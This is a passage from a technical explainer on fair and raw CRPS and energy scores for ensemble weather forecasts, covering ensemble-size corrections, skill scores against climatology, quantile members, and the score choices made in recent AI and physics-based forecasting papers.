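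Ferro extends the argument to any kind of outcome. With only one member, the only fair scores are trivial ones that cannot distinguish between reasonable distributions, and all nontrivial scores can favour forecasts with too little spread. Evaluating a predictive distribution through its samples therefore requires at least two members per forecast.

### A seasonal rainfall example

Ferro applies both scores to seasonal rainfall forecasts from ECMWF and from Météo-France, the French weather service.

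| Forecasts | Raw CRPS (mm per month) | Fair CRPS (mm per month) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 51 | 49 | 8.8 |
| Météo-France | 42 | 39 | 6.5 |

The correction lowers both systems' scores by a similar amount, about 5%, and leaves Météo-France ahead. The standard errors are far larger than either change. Ferro reports much the same for the Brier score at various thresholds, where the order of the two systems occasionally changes, but only when the gap between them is small relative to its standard error. The correction therefore matters little when, as here, the two raw scores have similar excesses and the data are few. It matters more when the systems differ in spread or number of members, or when a very large set of cases makes small differences detectable.

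### The energy score

The proof for the CRPS never uses the fact that the members are single numbers. Replacing the absolute differences by straight-line distances gives

fair energy score = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,

and counting pairs in the same way shows that its expected value is ES(F, y) for every M of at least 2. Since the energy score is strictly proper, the fair version is strictly fair.

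The fair energy score is also an average over pairs of members. Each pair contributes half the extra distance of going from one member to the other through the observation instead of directly. A detour is never shorter than the direct route, so the fair energy score is never negative. A pair contributes zero only if the observation lies exactly on the straight line between its two members, which practically never happens when a forecast covers several quantities.

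The two forecasts for neighbouring towns show the difference when each is treated as a two-member ensemble and 10 °C is observed in both towns. One ensemble has the members "both 10" and "both 20", and the other has "10 and 20" and "20 and 10". The fair CRPS for each town is 0 in both ensembles, because 10 lies at the edge of the interval from 10 to 20. The fair energy score is 0 for the first ensemble, which has a member equal to the outcome, and 2.9 for the second. The raw energy scores are 3.5 and 6.5.

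The scoringrules guide gives the same correction for every score built from an average distance to the observation and an average distance between draws. These include the variogram score, which compares how much the quantities differ from one another in the forecast and in the observation. Its fair version can be negative because it uses squared differences, which can violate the triangle inequality.

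Pacchiardi and colleagues gave an unbiased estimate of the energy score that averages over distinct pairs in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization* (2021, published in a journal in 2024). Landry, Monteleoni and Charantonis later used the raw energy score in *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025), writing that to their knowledge nobody had proposed a multivariate equivalent of the fair CRPS. Weather forecasters may have overlooked the earlier work because it called its formula an unbiased estimate rather than a fair score.

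The formula is now in common use. Landry, Monteleoni and Charantonis themselves adopted it, with the divisor 2M(M − 1), in *STIPP* (January 2026). *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) uses it to compare ensembles of different sizes, and *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) extends the correction to scores for whole weather maps. Zhou and colleagues give a full proof that the formula is unbiased.

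The missing correction affected one of the 2025 results. Landry and colleagues varied the number of members their model generated, and the raw energy score improved steadily as the number grew. Relative to 51 members, it was 4.3% worse with 16 members and 1.6% better with 256. The model draws every member the same way, so adding members does not change the predictive distribution. For a reliable forecast, the excess of 1/M alone would make the score 4.2% worse with 16 members and 1.5% better with 256. Almost all of the apparent gain therefore comes from the shrinking excess. With only two members, the reported score was 90% worse, and the excess explains about half of that. Landry and colleagues cautioned that the raw score made these comparisons hard to interpret.

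### All pairs or two batches

Another way to get an unbiased energy score is to draw two separate batches of n members. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, do this for a weather model that outputs a multivariate normal distribution, from which they can draw as many members as they like. They average the distance from the first batch to the observation, then subtract half the average distance between each member of the first batch and its partner in the second:

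(1/n) Σₖ ‖Xₖ − y‖ − (1/(2n)) Σₖ ‖Xₖ − X'ₖ‖.

The members of each couple are independent, so the estimate is unbiased. It is also an average of n independent terms, so its variance falls in proportion to 1/n and is easy to estimate. With n = 1,000, the value used in their weather experiments, the pair term needs 1,000 distances, whereas averaging over all pairs in one batch of 1,000 needs 499,500.

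The two-batch estimate takes less computation than the all-pairs score, but it is noisier. For the same draws, the all-pairs score is the average of the two-batch estimate over every way of dividing the draws into pairs, and averaging cannot increase the variance. For a reliable normal forecast of one quantity, the two-batch estimate has a variance of about 0.58/n. The all-pairs score from just one batch of n draws has a variance of about 0.40/n when n is large, so it is more precise with half as many draws.

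Splitting the ensemble loses more precision when there are few members. In the same normal example, splitting ten members into two batches of five gives a variance of 0.117, almost three times the 0.042 from using all pairs. Ten members have only 45 pairwise distances, which take trivial computation compared with running a weather model ten times. Two batches make sense only when draws take almost no computation and are so numerous that computing the distances would take most of the time.

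### How noisy the fair score is

An unbiased score can still be inaccurate for a single ensemble. Zamo and Naveau measured the noise by fixing one observation near the centre of a normal distribution, where the true CRPS is 0.24, and drawing 1,000 ensembles of each size from that distribution. With fewer than 50 members, the middle half of the errors extended more than 10% of the true score in each direction. The figure was about 7% with 100 members and 4% with 300. Tripling the number of members thus divided the error by roughly √3, the usual rate for averages of random draws.

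They then averaged the scores over many forecasts with varying observations. With ten members, the average raw score settled after about 300 forecasts, but at the wrong value. The average fair score came closer to the correct value, even with few members and few forecasts.

Zamo and Naveau conclude from their simulations that the fair score is unbiased only above about 20 members, but the proof shows that it is unbiased for every M from 2 upwards. They probably reached this conclusion because they judged the bias from intervals containing the middle 10%, 50% or 95% of the errors, and the scores of small ensembles are skewed. For the observation they fixed, half of all two-member ensembles have one member on each side of it and score exactly zero. The other half score enough to bring the mean to the correct value of 0.24, but the typical score is far from that value.

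### Sorting and software

For a single quantity, sorting the members removes the need to compute every distance. Let x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍M₎ be the members in order. Across all pairs, the member in position i is the larger one i − 1 times and the smaller one M − i times, so

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y| − (1/(M(M − 1))) Σᵢ (2i − M − 1) x₍ᵢ₎.

For the members 1, 2 and 4, the weights 2i − M − 1 are −2, 0 and 2, the weighted sum is 6, and the score is 4/3 − 6/6 = 1/3. Replacing M(M − 1) by M² gives the raw CRPS. The work grows as M log M with sorting, whereas it grows as M² with all pairs, which makes little difference for ten members but a great deal for thousands. Vectors have no natural order, so the energy score still needs all the pairs.

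Software packages differ in which score they calculate and what they call it. By default, the scoringrules package calculates the raw score, treating an ensemble as a distribution in its own right on the grounds that people usually have to make decisions with the members they have. Users must ask for the fair version. The Python package scores offers both through `crps_for_ensemble`, where `method='ecdf'` (for "empirical cumulative distribution function") gives the raw CRPS and `method='fair'` the fair one. In its tutorial, ten temperature forecasts between 1.2 and 5.0, with an observation of 4.5, have a raw score of 1.111 and a fair score of 1.056.

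The abbreviation PWM, for "probability weighted moment", refers to two different formulas. Taillardat and colleagues proposed the first, a sorted formula, in 2016, and Zamo and Naveau prove that it equals the fair CRPS for every ensemble. The scoringrules guide uses the same name for a version that multiplies the pair term by (M − 1)/M and equals the raw CRPS, so two programs can report different "PWM" scores for the same forecast and observation.

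The surest way to check which score a program calculates is to run it on an ensemble whose raw and fair scores are known. For the members 1, 2 and 4 and the observation 3, the raw CRPS is 0.667 and the fair CRPS is 0.333.

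## Judging how much the number of members matters

The fair correction can change which forecasting system scores better, depending on how many members each system has and how much the systems differ in spread.

### A ranking that reverses

Two systems predict an outcome that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first draws its members from that distribution. The second has the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.7. Their expected raw CRPS depends on the number of members, M, as follows.

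| Members M | Correct spread (σ = 1) | Narrow spread (σ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8463 | 0.7765 |
| 5 | 0.6770 | 0.6580 |
| 11 | 0.6155 | 0.6149 |
| 12 | 0.6112 | 0.6119 |
| 50 | 0.5755 | 0.5869 |
| infinitely many | 0.5642 | 0.5790 |

The narrow system scores better than the correct one with 5 members (0.658 against 0.677) but worse with infinitely many (0.579 against 0.564). The ranking reverses between 11 and 12 members, although neither predictive distribution changes.

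The narrow distribution is worse by 0.0148 at any ensemble size, but its excess is smaller, at 0.395/M against 0.564/M, because the excess is proportional to spread. The narrow system therefore has the better raw score as long as 0.169/M is larger than 0.0148, which holds for up to 11 members. With five members, a spread of 0.7 is very close to the one that gets the best raw score, so few other normal forecasts could beat the correct one by more.

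For a normal forecast with any σ below 1, the break-even ensemble size is

M = (1 + σ + √(2(1 + σ²)))/(1 − σ),

which is very nearly 4/(1 − σ) − 2. A forecast with half the correct spread loses to the correct one from 7 members upwards, one with 80% of it from 19, and one with 90% only from 39. Small faults in spread thus need large ensembles before the raw score ranks them properly. They also cost little: the forecast with 90% of the correct spread has an expected CRPS only 0.3% worse than the best.

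Unequal ensemble sizes distort the comparison further. If the narrow system has 50 members and the correct one has 10, their expected raw scores are 0.587 and 0.621, so the narrow system looks 5% better even though its predictive distribution is 3% worse.

### The 1 + 1/M law

The excess in the raw score of a reliable ensemble is 1/M of its expected CRPS, whatever the shape of the distribution, so

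expected raw CRPS with M members = (1 + 1/M) × expected CRPS with infinitely many.

In the table, the ratio of the five-member score to the infinite-member score is 1.2 for the correct forecast, as expected from the law, but only 1.14 for the narrow one.

Leutbecher's slides, *Ensemble size*, attribute the same law for the Brier score to Richardson (2001). Because the law holds at every threshold, it also holds for a CRPS that weights thresholds unequally, such as one that covers only extreme values.

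The law gives the value of extra members for a reliable system. As Leutbecher writes it, going from M₁ to M₂ members changes the expected score by

100 × (M₁ − M₂)/(M₂(M₁ + 1)) per cent.

Doubling an ensemble from 5 to 10 members lowers the score by 8%, and doubling it from 50 to 100 lowers it by 1%. Cutting an ensemble from 50 members to 20 raises the score by 3%.

### A test with 200 members

Real ensembles are never perfectly reliable, so Leutbecher tested the law on one. He ran ECMWF's forecasting model with 200 members on a 29 km grid, coarser than the operational one, for 92 start dates from June to August 2016. He calculated the ratio of the raw to the fair CRPS for ensembles of 2, 4, 8, 20, 50, 100 and 200 members. Each size had 120 data points, one for each combination of 15 lead times, four upper-air variables (the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, temperature at 850 hPa,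 and west–east wind at 850 and 200 hPa) and two regions (the northern and southern extratropics).

The results followed the law closely. Fifty members scored 2% worse than infinitely many would, and 200 members 0.5% worse.

Part of this agreement follows from arithmetic. The raw score of any ensemble equals the fair score plus 1/M times half the mean distance between different members, so the ratio must approach 1 as M grows. But the data could have contradicted the size of the effect. The ratio equals 1 + 1/M only if half the mean pair distance equals the fair CRPS, as it does in a reliable ensemble. For the narrow forecast with σ = 0.7, half the mean pair distance is only 68% of the CRPS, so 50 members would score 1.4% worse than infinitely many instead of 2%. The test therefore shows that ECMWF's spread was about right, on average, for these variables. It doesn't cover the tropics or surface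 quantities such as rainfall, where an ensemble with too little spread would gain less from extra members than the law predicts.

The loss is larger for a user who needs the tail of the distribution. Suppose that protecting a site against high wind costs 2% of the damage that an unprotected site would suffer. Protection then pays whenever the chance of damaging wind is above 2%, so the decision depends on the 98% quantile, the value that the wind has a 2% chance of exceeding. The quantile score measures how good such a forecast is. For a forecast quantile q at level α and an observation y, it is

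2 × (1{y < q} − α) × (q − y),

where 1{y < q} equals 1 if the observation falls below the quantile and 0 otherwise. At the 98% level, an observation above the quantile costs 49 times as much as one the same distance below it. The CRPS is the integral of this score over all levels from 0 to 1.

In Leutbecher's simulations with a normal distribution, the quantile score at the 98% level was 7% worse with 50 members than with infinitely many, and 2% worse with 200. A 50-member ensemble has on average one member above the true 98% quantile, so the estimate depends heavily on where one or two members fall. For the median, the score with 50 members is only about 1.6% worse. Leutbecher concluded that 50 members are too few for operational forecasts.

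### Converting a score to another ensemble size

Ferro and colleagues give two formulas for estimating the raw CRPS that a system with m members would have had with M members. Both need exchangeable members, because otherwise nobody knows how additional members would behave. The first assumes nothing else:

score with M members = score with m members − ((M − m)/(2Mm)) × D,

where D is the average distance between different members, averaged over all the forecasts. The second assumes in addition that the ensemble is reliable, and follows from the 1 + 1/M law:

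score with M members = score with m members × m(M + 1)/(M(m + 1)).

To convert the two systems' scores from 5 members to 50, the first formula subtracts 0.09 (45/500) times D from each score, and the second multiplies each score by 0.85 (255/300).

| | Correct spread | Narrow spread |
|---|---|---|
| Raw CRPS with 5 members | 0.677 | 0.658 |
| Average pair distance D | 1.128 | 0.790 |
| Converted to 50 members, reliability not assumed | 0.575 | 0.587 |
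| Converted to 50 members, reliability assumed | 0.575 | 0.559 |
| Exact value for 50 members | 0.575 | 0.587 |

Both formulas are correct for the reliable system. For the narrow one, the second formula gives a score that is too good. It also leaves the narrow system ranked ahead, because it multiplies the scores of all systems with the same m by the same number and so can never change their order. Comparisons of systems that may differ in reliability should use the first formula.

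Unlike the first formula, the second works with m = 1, where there are no pairs and D is undefined. For infinitely many members, it gives half the single forecast's score. This is valid only if the single forecast is a random draw from a reliable predictive distribution. A forecaster's best guess is not such a draw, so its error should not be halved.

The Brier score, used for yes-or-no events, has a matching conversion. If q is the share of members that predict the event, subtracting (M − m)/(M(m − 1)) times the average of q(1 − q) converts the score from m to M members. For the rain forecast in which 6 of 24 members predicted more than 5 mm, going to 50 members lowers the expected score by 0.004.

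Leutbecher and Baran (2024) made similar adjustments to the logarithmic score of a multivariate normal distribution fitted to the members. Unlike the raw scores, their fair scores were nearly the same for ensembles of 8 to 100 members.

Letting M go to infinity in the first formula gives the fair CRPS, so fair scores can be compared between ensembles of any size. *Otter Weather* (2026), for example, compares AI weather models using the fair CRPS from only five members each, and the scores stay stable when the number of members changes. Raw scores from five members would be about 20% too high for a reliable model.

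Another approach is to score random subsets of the larger ensemble. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) compares a generative model that produces 90 members with a physics-based model that has four. Its main comparison averages the raw score over many random four-member subsets of the 90. This removes a large advantage for the larger ensemble, because for a reliable system the raw CRPS of 90 members is 19% lower than that of four. The raw score still favors narrow forecasts, since with four members a normal forecast scores best when its spread is 0.63 of the correct value. The paper therefore does not call the four-against-four score unbiased, and it adds the fair CRPS as a check.

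With ensembles of around 50 members, the choice between the raw and fair scores rarely matters much. In *Sonny-ENS* (2026), replacing the fair score with the raw one changes the skill of a 51-member AI ensemble relative to each reference system by at most 0.56 percentage points. When both systems have about 50 members and similar spread, each raw score is about 2% too high, and most of the excess cancels in the ratio of the two scores.

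### Skill scores and the reference forecast

A skill score compares a system with a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (score of the system)/(score of the reference).

The skill score is 0 for a system that is as good as the reference and 1 for a perfect forecast. In seasonal forecasting, the usual reference is climatology, the long-run frequencies of the possible outcomes. Seasonal forecasters often predict three categories, such as colder than usual, normal and warmer than usual, and score their forecasts with the ranked probability score (RPS), the sum of the Brier scores at the boundaries between categories.

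Climatology has an unfair advantage in this comparison because its probabilities are exact, like those of an infinite ensemble of random draws from the historical record. An ensemble of M such draws is based on the same information about the coming season, but by the 1 + 1/M law its score is higher by a fraction 1/M. Its skill relative to climatology is therefore −1/M, or −11% with nine members.

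A useful forecast can lose all its apparent skill in the same way. If a reliable system has skill s with infinitely many members, it has

s − (1 − s)/M

with M members, which is negative whenever s is below 1/(M + 1). A nine-member system therefore needs a true skill above 10% to show any skill at all, and seasonal forecasts outside the tropics often have less than that.

Suppose three categories are equally likely. Climatology then has an expected RPS of 0.444. A reliable system whose RPS would be 0.420 with infinitely many members has a true skill of 5.5% against climatology. With nine members, its RPS is 0.467 and its skill is −5%.

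In 2005 Müller, Appenzeller and colleagues, in *A Debiased Ranked Probability Skill Score to Evaluate Probabilistic Ensemble Forecasts*, proposed a reference that is also penalized for its finite size. They replaced climatology with a random ensemble of M members and estimated its score by sampling repeatedly from the historical record. In the example, the nine-member reference has an RPS of 0.494, and the skill is again 5.5%.

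Müller and colleagues applied the new score to ECMWF's forecasts of winter near-surface temperature, and the results depended much less on ensemble size than before. They also estimated that, with 40 members and 15 years of past forecasts, a climate signal had to be larger than about 0.3 times the noise for skill to be detectable.

Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2006), in *Bias of ranked probability and Brier skill scores*, treated the same bias analytically. They concluded that extra members do not raise prediction skill as such, and that their benefit is to make the skill estimate more statistically significant. Their formula adds a term to the score of climatology, and Tippett (2008), in *Comment on “The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores”*, simplified it to

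(1/M) × the sum of C(1 − C) over the category boundaries,

where C is the long-run probability of an outcome below the boundary. For three equally likely categories the sum is 2/9 + 2/9 = 4/9, which is also the RPS of climatology, so the term is 1/M of that score. In their slides Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2007), in *The discrete Brier and ranked probability skill scores*, call the term the "intrinsic (un)reliability" of the ensemble. It is the penalty that M random draws incur because their shares scatter around the true probabilities.

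Tippett proved that the size-matched reference gives the correct skill for every reliable system, because the factor 1 + 1/M multiplies the scores of both the system and the reference and so cancels. The method fails for unreliable systems, which have a different factor. Tippett simulated a million forecasts for each of several systems, some of which were over-confident, meaning that their members agreed with one another better than they agreed with the observations. The size-matched reference overestimated the skill of the over-confident systems. For the very over-confident one, the error was larger than the error from using plain climatology.

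The reason is again that the excess grows with spread. A random ensemble from the historical record has as much spread as the climate itself, so its excess is large. An over-confident ensemble has a smaller excess, which makes its skill look better against such a reference. If the coming season is unpredictable and the climate follows a normal distribution with σ = 1, the narrow system with σ = 0.7 and five members has a skill of 2.8% against a five-member reference, although its true skill is −2.6%. Skill computed as one minus the ratio of the fair CRPS to the score of the full climatological distribution equals the true skill on average, here −2.6%, whether or not the system is reliable.

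Jolliffe and Stephenson considered a stricter reference for yes-or-no events, because some random ensembles still show positive skill against the reference of Müller and colleagues. If an event happens a quarter of the time, a two-member ensemble that never predicts it has an average Brier score of 0.25. Two random draws with the right probability average 0.281, so the ensemble that never predicts the event has a skill of 11%. Their reference is the best average score that any random ensemble of the same size can get. No random ensemble can then show positive skill on average, but the reference is a forecast with the wrong probabilities.

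The same problem arises when forecasters combine models. Weigel and colleagues mixed two nine-member ensembles constructed to have no skill. The uncorrected skill was least negative when the two had equal weight, because the mixture then behaves like a single ensemble of 18 members. A mixture with weights w and 1 − w has an effective size of 9/(w² + (1 − w)²), and using that size in the correction brings the skill to zero for every w. On real summer temperature forecasts from ECMWF and the Met Office, the combination had a better uncorrected score than the better of the two models in many places. After the correction, it still did so only where both models were highly under-dispersive.

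### Testing model versions with few members

Leutbecher also examined whether developers can use a few members to judge if a change to a weather model will help the 50-member ensemble that users receive.

According to the abstract of its journal version, *Ensemble size* used five experiments with 50 members. Two added a representation of model uncertainty, which randomly perturbs the model's equations and so increases the ensemble's spread. The other three changed the grid spacing from 29 km to 18 km or 45 km. The paper compared the conclusions drawn from all 50 members with those drawn from a few of them, using both the raw and the fair CRPS.

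With few members, the raw score can be misleading for tropical wind at 850 hPa. His slides compare two versions of the ensemble, R and O, with a third, N, which apparently has no representation of model uncertainty. With 50 members, the differences in raw CRPS from N lie between −0.2 and 0 m/s, so R and O are better. With four members, the plotted range is from −0.13 m/s to slightly above zero. With two, it is from −0.07 to 0.11 m/s for one choice of members and from −0.05 to 0.13 m/s for another, so an improvement can look like a deterioration.

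If a change increases the mean pair distance by 0.4 m/s, the excess in the raw CRPS grows by 0.1 m/s with two members, 0.05 m/s with four, and only 0.004 m/s with 50. With two members, a real improvement of 0.08 m/s would therefore look like a loss of 0.02 m/s.

The fair score removes the shift. For the tropical wind, the fair differences lie between −0.2 and 0 m/s with 2, 4 and 50 members, which is also the range of the raw differences with 50. The agreement is weaker for temperature at 850 hPa in the northern extratropics, where the fair differences have the same sign with 4 members as with 50 but spread over 0.1 °C instead of 0.05 °C. A few members can therefore be enough to show whether a change helps and still give a poor estimate of how much. Part of the discrepancy may arise because ECMWF generates its members in pairs, so they are not fully exchangeable.

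Leutbecher concluded that two to four members may be enough for standard tests, provided that the members are exchangeable and the developers use fair scores. They can then use the computing time they save to run more start dates. Suppose a developer has enough computing time for 100 runs of a reliable system that issues a normal forecast with σ = 1. The standard error of the average fair CRPS is 0.10 with two members on each of 50 independent dates, but 0.29 with 50 members on each of two dates, because the score varies much more between dates than between large ensembles for the same date.

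The advantage of using more dates with fewer members shrinks when the developer compares two versions on the same dates, because much of the variation between dates then cancels. The remaining noise comes mainly from drawing the members, and for a fixed number of runs its variance is about 40% larger with two members per date than with ten. More dates still sample more kinds of weather, which matters if a change helps in some situations and harms in others.

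## Choosing the score by what the members stand for

The right score depends on what the members represent. Leutbecher recommends fair scores to developers, who use a few members to learn about the model that generated them. Someone who reads the chance of rain directly from the share of wet members has a different question, as does a forecaster who issues ten quantiles instead of ten random draws.

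### Three readings of an ensemble

Fricker and colleagues represent a forecaster's beliefs about the outcome as a probability distribution. They call an evaluation fair if the forecaster, on learning afterwards which score was used, would not wish to have issued a different forecast. They judge in hindsight because evaluators often cannot tell forecasters the score in advance. Applying this test requires knowing how the ensemble members relate to the forecaster's distribution, and the paper gives three possibilities.

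A forecaster may consider the members the only possible values, all equally likely. Rainfall members of 1, 2 and 4 mm would then mean that 3 mm cannot happen. In this case the step function is the forecaster's whole distribution, so the raw CRPS is a proper score for it. Fricker and colleagues say that forecasters rarely intend an ensemble this way.

Alternatively, each member may be a stated property of the distribution, such as its mean, median or another quantile. A suitable score has its best expected value when the forecaster states that property truthfully. The squared error is suitable for the mean, the absolute error for the median and the quantile score for any quantile. If the members represent different properties, the evaluator adds the matching scores.

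According to the paper, the members are most often meant to be a random sample from the distribution. The fair score is designed for this case.

Forecasters often don't specify how to interpret their ensembles. For example, the CMIP5 archive of climate predictions, which Fricker and colleagues used, includes no guidance on this. The evaluator then has to choose an interpretation and score the ensembles accordingly.

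### Members as quantiles

The raw CRPS also suits one particular set of quantiles. Bröcker (2012), in *Evaluating raw ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score*, established a relation between the CRPS and the quantile score. For members in increasing order, x₍₁₎ to x₍M₎, it is

raw CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ 2 × (1{y < x₍ᵢ₎} − τᵢ) × (x₍ᵢ₎ − y), with τᵢ = (i − ½)/M.

Each summand is the quantile score of one member at the level τᵢ, which equals |x₍ᵢ₎ − y| + (1 − 2τᵢ)(x₍ᵢ₎ − y). The first terms average to the mean distance from the observation. The factors 1 − 2τᵢ sum to zero, so the observation cancels from the second terms, which average to minus the pair term of the raw score.

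For the members 1, 2 and 4 and the observation 3, the levels are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. The quantile scores are 2/3, 1 and 1/3. Their average is 2/3, which equals the raw CRPS found earlier.

A quantile score has its best expected value at the true quantile, so a forecaster who can choose every member freely does best by issuing the true quantiles at the levels (i − ½)/M. For ten members, these levels are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If the members are instead drawn at random, the best distribution to draw from is cut off at the true quantiles for the lowest and highest of these levels, 1/(2M) and 1 − 1/(2M).

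The normal example with σ = 1 shows the size of the gain. In the table, the random draws and the quantiles both come from the true distribution, whose expected CRPS is 0.564. The random draws have the usual relative excess of 1/M, and the quantiles avoid most of it.

| Members M | Raw CRPS, random draws | Raw CRPS, quantiles | Fair CRPS, same quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.846 | 0.636 | 0.298 |
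| 5 | 0.677 | 0.578 | 0.455 |
| 10 | 0.621 | 0.568 | 0.509 |

With ten well-placed quantiles, the raw score is less than 1% above the score of the full distribution. The fair score is 10% too low, because it corrects for a sampling error that quantiles do not have. The fair score also gives a bad incentive to a forecaster who chooses the members, because its expected value is best at the levels (i − 1)/(M − 1), which put the two outermost members at the ends of the possible range. With two members, the observation then always falls between them, and the fair score is always perfect.

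An ensemble of quantiles at the levels (i − ½)/M nevertheless fails the usual check on reliability, a flat rank histogram. An observation falls between a given pair of neighbouring members with probability 1/M, but below the lowest member or above the highest with probability only 1/(2M) each. With ten members, the nine inner positions of the histogram each receive 10% of the observations and the two outer ones 5%. A forecaster would normally take the low ends as a sign of too much spread. Bröcker warns that anyone who evaluates the ensemble with rank histograms must allow for these unequal probabilities.

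A flat histogram requires quantiles at the levels i/(M + 1). In the normal example, ten such quantiles have an expected raw CRPS of 0.572 instead of 0.568. A flat histogram and the lowest expected raw CRPS therefore require different members, but with ten members the scores differ by less than 1%.

### Fixed points in several dimensions

Vectors have no natural order, so a forecast of several quantities has no direct equivalent of the levels (i − ½)/M. Well-placed points still get a lower raw energy score than random draws. For two independent normal quantities with standard deviation 1, the full distribution has an expected energy score of 0.89. The expected raw score is 1.11 for four random draws from that distribution and 0.94 for four fixed points at the corners of a square, each 1.1 from the centre.

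Hargenrader, Calvello and Chen (2026), in *Attention Kernels for Learning Maps Between Heavy-Tailed Measures*, encountered this effect with much larger sets. They trained neural networks to turn one set of 16,384 points in the plane into another, then measured the energy distance, with self-pairs included, between the output and a random sample from the correct target distribution. Two independent samples from the same target have a positive distance on this measure, so the paper uses the typical distance between such samples as a reference for perfect random sampling. It notes that a network's points can score below this reference.

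A network can score below the reference without having learned something better than the truth. For samples of N points, the expected reference is 2E‖X − X'‖/N, and each set's sampling error contributes half of it. A network that outputs all its points together can space them more evenly than random draws would be, which removes most of its own half. Its score can therefore fall to about half the reference, but no lower on average.

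### The case for the raw score

Two prominent AI weather models report the raw CRPS. One, *GenCast* (2023), generates ensembles with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into forecasts. It takes its starting conditions from a physics-based ensemble with a fixed number of members, so it has to reuse them to produce a larger ensemble. The fair score estimates the result for an infinite ensemble, and the paper argues that it would not correctly represent this reuse.

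*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for using the raw score on Google's 64-member ensemble. First, the members come from two separately trained networks, which violates the fair score's assumption that they are independent draws from one distribution. Second, the raw score evaluates the forecasts that users would receive, whereas the fair score estimates how a theoretical infinite ensemble would score.

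The second reason is stronger. A user who acts on the members alone, treating each as equally likely, relies on exactly the step function that the raw CRPS evaluates. If a narrower distribution produces better step functions, this user is better off with it. The score of the underlying distribution is of little use to someone who will never see that distribution. The raw score also rewards larger ensembles, and this user does benefit from the extra members because they make the probabilities steadier.

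Siegert and colleagues accept this argument but point out that an ensemble tuned for the best raw score no longer behaves like the real world, so nobody should treat its members as possible futures. This matters, for example, when scientists use single members of a global forecast to drive a detailed regional model. They need members that resemble the observation, even if the probabilities read from the shares of members become slightly worse.

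If the members are dependent, the fair score is no longer a reliable estimate of the model's quality, but that doesn't make the raw score a good one. The raw score needs no assumption about the members, because it describes the ensemble's step function exactly, however they were produced. As an estimate of the model's quality, it still has the excess from pairing each member with itself.

Ferro's argument for the fair score starts from the model that generates the ensemble instead of the issued members. Under the raw score, a forecaster who samples from the correct distribution can score worse than one who never samples extremes. An evaluator who treats the members as random draws would then be penalizing forecasters for sampling correctly. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses the fair CRPS for the more practical reason that average scores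 then converge to the same value whatever the ensemble size. It still reports the ordinary error of the ensemble mean, which depends on M.

With 50 to 60 members, the two positions lead to nearly the same numbers, but with five members the choice of score can decide the ranking. Rasp and colleagues call the differences small at about 50 members. In the normal example, the raw score with 64 members ranks a narrow forecast ahead of the correct one only if the narrow forecast's spread is too small by less than about 6%, and the loss from such an error is tiny.

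Using the fair score for one ensemble and the raw score for another can bias a comparison. Rasp and colleagues had only 48 of the 51 members of the physics-based ECMWF ensemble, so they gave that ensemble the fair score and their own model, WeatherNext 3, the raw one. For a reliable ensemble, the fair score is about 2% lower than the raw score of 51 members, so the comparison understates WeatherNext 3's lead. To keep the users' view for both models, they could have converted the ECMWF ensemble's raw score from 48 members to 51 with the formula of Ferro and colleagues.

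### Cutting the larger ensemble to size

An evaluator can also give two ensembles the same size by discarding members from the larger one. Siegert and colleagues did this with random subsets and averaged the scores over 1,000 repetitions. They note that the method takes more computation than a corrected score and cannot estimate how an ensemble would score with more members.

Repeated subsampling is unnecessary for the CRPS and the energy score, because the average raw score over all subsets of a given size has an exact formula. It is the same formula that converts a raw score between ensemble sizes without assuming reliability. For example, with members 1, 2 and 4 and the observation 3, the three possible pairs have raw CRPS values of 1.25, 0.75 and 0.50, which average 0.83. The formula also gives 0.83 by adding D/12 to the three-member score of 2/3, where D = 2 is the average distance between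 different members. Random subsets remain useful for scores that have no such formula.

Discarding members also discards information about rare outcomes. Four members provide very little information about a value that the weather exceeds one time in fifty. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* compares its 90-member model with a four-member one on equal terms, but treats the four-member quantile score as secondary and evaluates the upper tail with all 90 members.

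*Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compares a 10-member ECMWF ensemble with 200-member ensembles generated by adding perturbations to each of a smaller set of corrected forecasts. The 200 members are therefore not independent, so the paper rejects the fair score. It replaces them with ten of their quantiles, to preserve the shape of their distribution, and computes the CRPS of both ten-member ensembles.

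This gives both ensembles ten members, but the ECMWF members are random draws, while the ten quantiles summarize 200 values. If both ensembles sampled the same normal distribution independently, the expected raw CRPS would be about 0.57 for the ten quantiles and 0.62 for the ten random members. The larger ensemble would look 8% better even though the underlying forecasts were the same. Using random subsets of ten would avoid this advantage, although the dependence among the 200 members would still complicate the comparison.

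### Choosing the formula by the type of ensemble

Zamo and Naveau tested which formula best estimates the true CRPS for ensembles of random draws and for ensembles of quantiles. For random ensembles, they recommend the fair score for estimating how an infinite ensemble would perform, and the raw score for evaluating the ensemble at its actual size.

For quantiles, they simulated two sets, one with Bröcker's levels (i − ½)/M and one with the "regular" levels 1/M, 2/M and so on, with the last slightly below 1. They drew 1,000 observations from a normal distribution and compared the estimates with the exact CRPS. With a few tens of Bröcker's quantiles, the raw score was closer to the exact CRPS than any other combination of levels and formula was with several hundred quantiles. The step function of Bröcker's quantiles lies sometimes above and sometimes below the forecast distribution function,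 so its errors partly cancel, whereas that of the regular quantiles always lies below. The fair score was too low for both sets.

Real quantile forecasts can also contain many repeated values, because some statistical methods can produce only certain quantiles and return the nearest lower one for every other level. When Zamo and Naveau used one such method to compute 1,002 quantiles of Canadian wind forecasts, they got only about a hundred different values on average. In their simulations with just 30 available levels, both formulas became inaccurate for either set of quantiles.

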